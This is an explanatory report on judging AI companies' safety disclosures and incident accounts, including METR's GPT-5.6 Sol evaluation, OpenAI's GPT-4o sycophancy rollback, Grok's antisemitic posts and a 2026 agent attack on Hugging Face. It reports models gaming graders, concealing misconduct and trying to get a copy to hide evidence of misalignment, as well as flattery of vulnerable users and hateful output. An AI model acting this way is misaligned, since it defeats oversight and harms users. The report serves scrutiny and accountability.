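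xAI (2025) kept both limits in the framework it wrote in December for California's SB 53. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) removed them and now bases the decision partly on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence. Two months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company stated that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge that could help make weapons. The public framework contains no figures for such thresholds, so readers can't check the statement. They can see only that the model scored 67.4% on the virology test, far above the human baseline.

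The card for Grok 4.6 also gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, from a modified test called MASK-Rectified. This test doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which fixes a weakness of examples like the zoo. But the 1.90% can't be compared with the 49% for Grok 4.1, because xAI changed the scoring. It can be compared with the 0.67% for Grok 4.5, which xAI scored by the same method.

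### METR's evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol

Sometimes a tester has to rely on other evidence because its main measurement fails, as METR did with GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had good access, including the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risks. It used its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, but detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent.

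In one case METR describes, GPT‑5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
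| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Neither of the other methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. But finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from doing the work, so counting those attempts as successes probably overstates it.

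METR still concluded that GPT‑5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This argument is reasonable when the threshold is far above anything earlier models could do. But part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging, and a trend can't reveal a sudden jump, which is one of the main things a pre-launch test should detect.

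METR also drew some reassurance from the model's bad behaviour. GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its practice of not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

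This reasoning is coherent, but METR could interpret either more or less visible misconduct as a bad sign in some circumstances, so it is hard to say what observation would have counted against the model. Catching a model that misbehaves openly is also weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a careful one. METR had concentrated on capabilities, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now, so its view of the model's tendencies relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose. And a developer can detect bad tendencies without containing them. GPT‑5.6 Sol was among the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face the following month.

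Because OpenAI had to approve the post, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A company that cites METR's work as independent confirmation should include that warning.

### Checking reports systematically

Readers can judge reports like these more consistently with a fixed list of questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The list has 28 items, some of which apply only to tests graded by people and others only to tests graded by a program.

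Several items address shortcomings in the reports discussed above. A company should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how many times it ran the test. It should also state what evidence would disprove its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down in advance. Safety reports rarely include two further items: how long the company had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. If OpenAI had published a report with the time available for interpretation when it launched GPT‑4o in May 2024, readers would have learned then, instead of from the press in July, that the Safety Advisory Group had little time to interpret the results.

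McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A company could answer every item and still have used a poor test, though readers could then see that it was poor. Some of the writers work at METR and SecureBio, which test models for AI companies, so they know the subject well but also help set the standard by which others will judge their work. STREAM has few items about the testers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had.

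*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of safety reports from 2026. Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's card for these two models with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results, because they depended on Anthropic's own test software, large computing budgets, or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar practices, but Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

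Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's safety setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It had also become worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT‑5.5. The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the rates themselves, since an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less worrying than one from 10% to 70%. Still, the criticism is fair if a card's summary leaves readers believing that safety improved in every area.

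A company can also revise its conclusion when the evidence gets worse. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can't tell from the two labels how much the risk increased.

### Reasons for withholding details

Companies have three main reasons for leaving details out. Some information is dangerous in itself, such as a test question that describes how to make a pathogen more infectious. Other information, such as test software and elicitation methods, is valuable to competitors. xAI reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. Finally, publishing a test can ruin it, because the questions may end up in later models' training data.

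These reasons justify keeping many questions and prompts secret. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold the number of attempts, the version tested, or the score that would have stopped the launch. Disclosing a limit of 60%, for example, would not teach anyone virology. A company can also publish a test's size and the kind of questions it contains without spoiling the questions.

When details really are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the safety report. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but they would no longer have to rely only on the company selling the model.

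Some omissions don't fit any of the three reasons. When xAI removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from its card for Grok 4, it also deleted a paragraph about the institute's findings. According to that paragraph, which AI Lab Watch had preserved, Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. The paragraph contained no dangerous instructions, trade secrets or test questions. The institute may have asked for the change, but xAI did not announce or explain it. xAI kept the more favourable claim that third-party testing had found Grok 4 less capable at hacking than a human professional.

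## What companies say after a failure

When a model misbehaves in public, the company usually publishes an explanation. The explanation can reveal more than a system card because it may have to cover the tests the company didn't run, the warnings it received and the decision to go ahead. But the company writes it while users are angry and lawyers may be reading, so it has a reason to settle on a cause that is easy to fix and doesn't embarrass senior staff.

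Five questions help to judge such an account:

1. **How soon did it come?** People who relied on the faulty model need to know quickly. A cause named within hours is often a guess, though, so the best order is a short notice at once and a full account later.
2. **Does it explain the cause?** The explanation should be specific enough to test, so that undoing the change makes the fault disappear. It should also cover why the model was vulnerable to that change.
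3. **Does it admit earlier warnings?** If nobody foresaw the failure, the company probably needs a new test. If its own staff foresaw it and lost the argument, a new test may not be enough.
4. **Does it identify what testing missed?** Without this, readers can't tell whether another fault of the same kind would get through.
5. **Can outsiders check the promised changes?** Anyone can look up whether a company published a document, but nobody outside can see whether it now listens more carefully to its testers.

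### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former government technologists, collects some of the reports. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

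By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Free users got it first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

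OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It did not explain how it had tested the update or whether anyone had objected. Willison called this post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report after a service outage.

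In the longer post, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

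A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training rewards an answer with the score

R = (1 − w)P + wU,

where P is the rating from the main signal, U is the rating from user feedback, and w is the weight of user feedback. An honest answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when w passes one third.

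Suppose w starts at 0.1 and each of two changes adds 0.15. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but both together raise w to 0.4 and training begins to reward flattery. A company that tests its changes only one at a time would miss this. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its explanation is plausible and fits the behaviour, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI did not publish the real values of w.

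The tests OpenAI did run mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It chose to launch, and on 2 May it called this "the wrong call". This is the most valuable admission in the post, because it shows that the problem was partly one of judgement as well as a missing test.

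### What reporters added

Seven months later, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The article gives the same main cause as OpenAI's account, but it makes the warnings look clearer.

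In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI did not mention these emails in either post. The emails concerned earlier versions, so they couldn't show that the April update would be worse, but they were a good reason to test for excessive validation before changing the model's personality again.

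OpenAI had also written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its internal hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But a reader of OpenAI's post would conclude that the testers felt only vaguely uneasy, when some had apparently identified the fault.

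Four employees told the reporters that people given the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. By then OpenAI treated the rate of return as an important measure of success, so the feature that made the model worse could also make it look better in the company's figures.

When OpenAI rolled back the April update, it told users that it had restored an earlier version of ChatGPT with "more balanced" responses. That version dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which suggests that the March update was part of the problem. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The March version was probably more balanced than the April one, but many users would have taken the announcement to mean that the problem was over.

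The Times identified almost 50 cases in which someone's mental health broke down while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. A version in use for only a few days can't account for all of these cases, so OpenAI's posts, which focused on one bad update, seem to have described the problem too narrowly. The cases don't establish how often flattery caused a crisis, since some of these people may have been ill already.

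Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote on X that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's 2 May post mentioned the system prompt only as part of the remedy. The message may have contributed much less than the training, but a complete account would have included it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised on 2 May to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In August, it published results from such tests in the GPT‑5 system card. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, which quotes the card, the main GPT‑5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT‑4o on a fixed set of prompts, scoring 0.052 against 0.145 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

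That is good evidence that OpenAI kept this promise, at least for GPT‑5. It doesn't prove that OpenAI solved the problem, because it designed and scored the test itself. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice. Such a model could do well on the new test and still mislead people. Georgetown Law points to public sycophancy tests, including one from Anthropic, whose results OpenAI could have reported next to its own. The Times notes that Anthropic developed such a test in 2022.

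In October 2025 OpenAI went further in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reported that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. The addendum also helps to check another promise. OpenAI had admitted that it didn't proactively announce the April update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. (Altman did post about the update on X, but the post contained only praise.) It promised to communicate even subtle updates and to list known limitations. With the October addendum, OpenAI did much more than that for one update, but a single example can't show that it kept this promise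 for every small change.

OpenAI had also written that it was working on letting users choose among several default personalities, and by November they could. The promise to hold back a launch because of bad behaviour, even when the figures look good, is the most important one and the hardest to verify, because the public never sees a version that OpenAI quietly rejects. The company could publish how many versions it rejected for bad behaviour, or have an outside auditor confirm that it rejects them.

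The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A target for daily use rewards some of the same qualities that made the April version popular in trials, though having such a target doesn't mean OpenAI broke its promise.

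### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies to users' posts. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested how to attack a user in his home, as Jewish Insider reported. Fourteen senators and two House members from both parties later wrote that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, in Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

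That evening the Grok account posted that xAI was removing the posts and had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The next day Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts". A fuller explanation followed late on Friday, 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it.

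xAI apologised and explained that an update to code used by the X account had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions and stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes an effect. It blamed three instructions, which it quoted. They told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer above its core values and to echo hateful posts earlier in a thread.

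In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to members of Congress that the failure was "a bug, plain and simple". She said that xAI had not changed the underlying model's training data or parameters, and that the fault was confined to the software connecting Grok to X.

### Could instructions alone have caused it?

Ian Bicking, a software developer, called it "very credulous" to blame the system prompt, because a small change to the instructions doesn't push other models into Nazism. Willison (2025) quoted the objection in *Grok 4* and added that, even if the instructions unlocked this behaviour, xAI must have a much looser approach to safety than other companies. In July, House members asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training.

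Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how chatbots respond. He also noted that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, which can contain a lot of misinformation and conspiracy theories. His remarks make xAI's explanation more believable, but they don't really conflict with Bicking's, because instructions can trigger behaviour that the training made possible.

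xAI's experiments can't settle how much each contributed. By changing the instructions while keeping the same model, the company could establish that the three lines made a difference for Grok. To find out whether Grok was unusually vulnerable, someone would have to give the same instructions and the same threads to other companies' models. If they stayed civil, Grok's training would be a large part of the explanation. xAI deserves credit for quoting the lines, because this allows outsiders to try at least a rough version of the experiment.

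Lim's statement that the underlying model "remained unaffected" means only that the update didn't alter the model. The model could therefore still have had a serious fault, and a well-trained model might have behaved differently. The statement also fits badly with Musk's first explanation, because being "too eager to please", as he put it, sounds like a property of the model.

User manipulation can't explain all of the posts either. Engadget reported that some came without any prompting towards Nazi themes, and the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that people had simply manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The instruction about offending people might account for some of the unprompted posts. xAI's explanation that Grok echoed other users applies only where those users had posted something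 hateful.

### The promises xAI had already made

xAI had given a similar explanation less than two months earlier. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. In The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the news site noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Yet the company called the July posts an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The technical causes may have differed, but this was the third time in about six months that xAI had blamed an improper or unintended change to Grok's instructions.

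Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises xAI made after the May incident. The company said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers.

xAI did publish prompts, but not all of them. Willison found that the line about people who are politically correct appeared nowhere in the published history. Before xAI explained the failure, he had guessed that two other lines, which were in the published prompts, were to blame. The incomplete publication had thus given a careful reader the wrong evidence. In Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged “xai”*, he recommended that xAI update the public collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

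xAI continued to publish for some time. In November the Future of Life Institute credited it with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), and found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta. The practice may since have lapsed. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, put the last change at six months earlier in a copy from the end of May 2026. That is weak evidence by itself, but Willison (2026) also described Anthropic that spring as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. If the tracker is right, xAI launched Grok 4.20 without adding its prompts.

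The promise about review is harder to judge. xAI described the July change as a code update that reactivated old instructions, so a review that covered only edits to the prompt might have missed it. The company has not said whether anyone reviewed the update. As for monitoring, xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. By its own timeline, the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. A team watching around the clock should have been able to switch off the replies sooner.

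### The launch of Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, one day after the posts and two days before the full explanation, and without a model card. If the fault was confined to the X account, there was less reason to delay a new model. But xAI had not yet published that finding, and that same day Musk was blaming Grok's willingness to please.

When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", with what xAI called "undesirable results". Users also noticed it searching for Musk's opinions. On 15 July xAI confirmed both faults and published the new instructions it had written to correct them. Among other things, xAI instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

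These disclosures were quick and specific. But if Grok is unusually sensitive to its instructions, adding more of them is a fragile fix. The Decoder reported that xAI also intended to correct Grok's searches for Musk's opinions by changing the model itself, which would be more robust. The Decoder also noted that the revised prompts still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. That condition makes the instruction more defensible, but it still depends on Grok's assessment of the evidence.

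### Comparing the two accounts

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Short post five days after the rollout began; full account three days later | Short statement the same day; full account three days later |
| The cause? | Several training changes combined, including a new signal from user ratings | Old instructions, with the blamed lines quoted; nothing on why the model was vulnerable |
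| Earlier warnings? | Admitted testers' doubts; left out the March emails | Called the incident isolated despite those in February and May |
| What testing missed? | No test for sycophancy; trials with users measured the wrong things | No gap identified |
| Checkable promises? | Sycophancy tests, with results published in August | Published prompts, which proved incomplete |

xAI was faster, and in one respect more exact. It quoted the instructions and gave the time of the change to within about an hour, while OpenAI published neither its reward weights nor the system message that McLaughlin mentioned. xAI's fault may also have been easier to trace, since it is simpler to remove a line of text than to retrain a model.

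OpenAI's account is much better on testing. It identified the missing test, described how its staff had reached the decision, and accepted that the decision was wrong. Lim insisted that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Either the evaluation of this update failed badly or her statement was too broad. Perhaps xAI tested the version it meant to release and didn't notice that the old instructions had come back in the one it released. If so, it could have explained this in a sentence.

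Even a small test of the finished product would probably have caught the problem. If only one in 100 replies was hateful, a sample of 300 independent replies would still very probably have included one, by the rule of three. The actual rate of hateful replies isn't public, but the frequency of the posts suggests the fault wasn't extremely rare. The test would have needed realistic threads from X, though, because harmless questions might not have triggered the fault.

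In their letter of 21 July, the senators and House members asked xAI which safety tests it completes before an update, whether any of them cover antisemitism, and whether there had been signs of trouble before the May and July updates. xAI could have answered with a short list of tests and dates. Lim promised additional testing before release in the August letter, which answered a separate inquiry from House members, but the passages that Jewish Insider quotes don't name any tests.

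### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Outsiders had sources besides OpenAI's own account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day, as Fortune reported.

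METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the agents' test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In 2025, the public had only OpenAI's explanation of what caused the sycophancy until reporters interviewed its staff months later. This time, outside researchers gave their own view of the cause within about six weeks. Such researchers still depend on the records a company gives them, but they can contradict its interpretation.

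OpenAI handled the incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, less well, because it delayed telling Australia. A thorough report published later can't make up for such a delay, because the operator of an affected system needs to know early so that it can check its records, close any weakness and decide whether to warn the public. Hugging Face had itself announced the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet, but when the developer is the first to know, everyone else depends on it to disclose what happened.

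In May 2025, OpenAI promised to communicate more proactively with users about updates to ChatGPT. But an agent can affect organisations that have never used the company's products. When that happens, readers should check when the company told the people affected as well as when it told the public.

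## What rankings of companies' safety disclosure show

Few people have time to read several long system cards before choosing a model, but they can use published rankings as a partial substitute. In the AI Safety Index, experts grade companies' safety practices. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score how much companies disclose. Both rely mainly on what the companies publish, so a low score can mean that a company tested badly or that it tested well but disclosed little.

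### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute released the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not answer this one.

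Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. The experts give each company one grade per domain instead of scoring each indicator, and they decide which indicators matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain and then averages the domain grades. Not every expert grades every domain, and the individual grades are confidential.

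The domain called Risk Assessment is the one to read for testing before launch. Its six indicators are:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- elicitation in those tests
- trials that measure whether a model helps people cause harm
- independent review of the company's own evaluations
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report safety flaws

Publishing test results also counts here, because much of the evidence comes from system cards. None of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain specifically measures whether a safety report came out on launch day. They include whether a company publishes its system prompts, has signed the EU's code of practice and reports serious incidents.

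The overall grade is a poor guide to a company's testing because testing makes up only a sixth of it. xAI has a D- for Risk Assessment, worth 0.7 points, and an overall score of 0.65. If its Risk Assessment grade rose to an A, worth 4.0, its overall score would rise by about (4.0 − 0.7)/6 = 0.55 points to 1.20, which is still a D.

### The grades in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how the grades changed from the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), to the July 2026 edition.

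| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) to C (2.28) | B to C+ | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) to C (2.01) | C+ to C+ | C to B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) to D+ (1.32) | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| xAI | D (1.17) to F (0.65) | D to D- | C to D |

OpenAI's lower overall grade means very little, because its score fell by only 0.03, to just under the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth. The institute gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

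The fall from B to C+ in Risk Assessment is larger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tested less. Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount, which suggests that the graders became stricter or that both companies had the same gaps. One such gap is that no company reported a human uplift trial (a test of how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm) for the model the panel graded. OpenAI has not mentioned such a randomised trial since its GPT‑5 card.

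The method changed too. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, though neither belongs to Risk Assessment. It also asked companies for more detail about their financial and other ties to outside testers. Two experts left the panel and one joined. If one of a domain's seven graders is replaced by someone who marks a full letter grade lower, the average falls by about 0.14 points, just over a third of the distance between a B- and a C+. With only four graders, it would fall by 0.25.

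### The evidence behind the grades

The institute publishes the evidence it gave the panel, which is more useful than the letter grades. For OpenAI, the panel considered GPT‑5.5, and two reviewers thought the company covered the widest range of risks. The institute lists outside tests by Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular and the American and British government institutes. But the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks, and the testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time.

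Google DeepMind also gave at least one tester two to three weeks. It pays its testers but says payment never depends on their conclusions. It publishes its own summaries of their findings. It changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests but described the changes in its documentation. OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had tested in their final rounds.

Outside testers finished their work on Meta's Muse Spark before Meta began using the model widely inside the company. Reviewers noted that Meta had done more testing than before but had left out manipulation. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no results on AI research ability. xAI also excludes model behaviour from its rewards for reporting flaws. The reviewers judged xAI on Grok 4.1, although the card for Grok 4.20 is dated two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

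All nine companies have the entry "Not Mentioned" for independent review. Outsiders test some of the models, but no company reported hiring anyone to check whether its own evaluations were accurate and properly interpreted.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies out of 100, using 100 indicators. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the index in 2023, and this latest edition was published in December 2025. The indicators cover safety testing, but also training data, model size, energy use and how people use the models.

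The average score fell 17 points from 2024, to 41, partly because the researchers added indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, while Google's fell by fewer than ten. xAI, which the researchers had not scored before, tied for last place with 14 points.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model scored for each company: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3. The choice of model matters most for xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* states that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. That is consistent with Grok 3's lack of a model card, but xAI had published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025.

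A low score may also reflect omissions that have little to do with safety. Google, OpenAI and xAI received no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Those details wouldn't tell a reader whether the model can help someone make a weapon. IBM came first with 95 points, which makes it very open but doesn't establish that its models are the safest.

### What Stanford's AI Index adds

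The AI Index is a separate annual survey of the whole field, despite the similar name. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and factual accuracy, "remains spotty".

Most cells in the report's table of such results are empty, according to AI News. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the benchmarks, and GPT‑5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. An empty cell means the developer didn't report that benchmark. The developer may have run other tests, and the report acknowledges that developers do internal red teaming and alignment testing, according to *The US-China AI gap closed. The responsible AI gap didn’t* (2026).

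OpenAI can do well in Risk Assessment and still leave most of Stanford's table blank because it relies heavily on its own tests, which can be harder and more relevant than public ones. But nobody can use those tests to compare OpenAI's models with Google's unless both companies run them. A few shared benchmarks in every safety report would help, even if a company based its safety decisions on other tests.

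### Where the rankings disagree

xAI did badly in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. This is less of an independent confirmation than it seems, because both sets of graders depend on the same company documents. If xAI tested something and never published it, both would probably miss it.

In December 2025, the two indexes differed sharply on how openly xAI shared information. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a C for Information Sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind, while the Transparency Index ranked it last. The panel's indicators included publishing system prompts and answering the institute's survey, and xAI had done both. The Transparency Index scores many more details of how a company built its model, and xAI had disclosed very little about Grok 3.

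The two rankings also put OpenAI and Google in opposite orders. The panel gave OpenAI a better grade than Google for Information Sharing, but the Transparency Index ranked OpenAI and Meta below the other four companies scored in every edition, including Google. One likely reason is that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, which has a large effect on the Information Sharing grade because that grade has only ten indicators.

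Meta's results went in opposite directions because it released a new model between the rankings. Its large fall in the Transparency Index concerned Llama 4, while its better grades in 2026 followed the long report on Muse Spark. A ranking is out of date for any company that has since launched an important model, so it helps to check which model a score covers before using it.

### Disclosure is not safety

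Two companies can rank in one order on Risk Assessment and in the opposite order on Current Harms. The panel gave the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud an F for Risk Assessment because it had published almost nothing about tests for severe risks. Alibaba received a C- for Current Harms, which is based on safety benchmarks run by outsiders and on known incidents. Meta did better than Alibaba on Risk Assessment, with a D+, but worse on Current Harms, with a D-.

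A high rank does not rule out a serious incident. The institute ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The grade concerned an earlier model and was not a forecast. The panel's comments were more informative than the grade, since the attack happened during an internal evaluation and the panel criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed. The panel advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely.

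### Counting documents

Recording that a company published a biology test is easier than judging whether the test could detect a dangerous model. In its evidence for the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages in each model card and labelled the amount of detail "minimal", "moderate" or "high". The 2026 evidence is better because it sets out each company's conclusion, stated reasons and methods. Still, the institute can't verify what companies tell it and writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful".

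Even a simple entry can be wrong. In its summary, the institute praises Meta because the company's rewards for reporting flaws "cover catastrophic risk factors". But in its evidence for the panel, the institute describes Meta's AI rewards programme as restricted to privacy and security issues.

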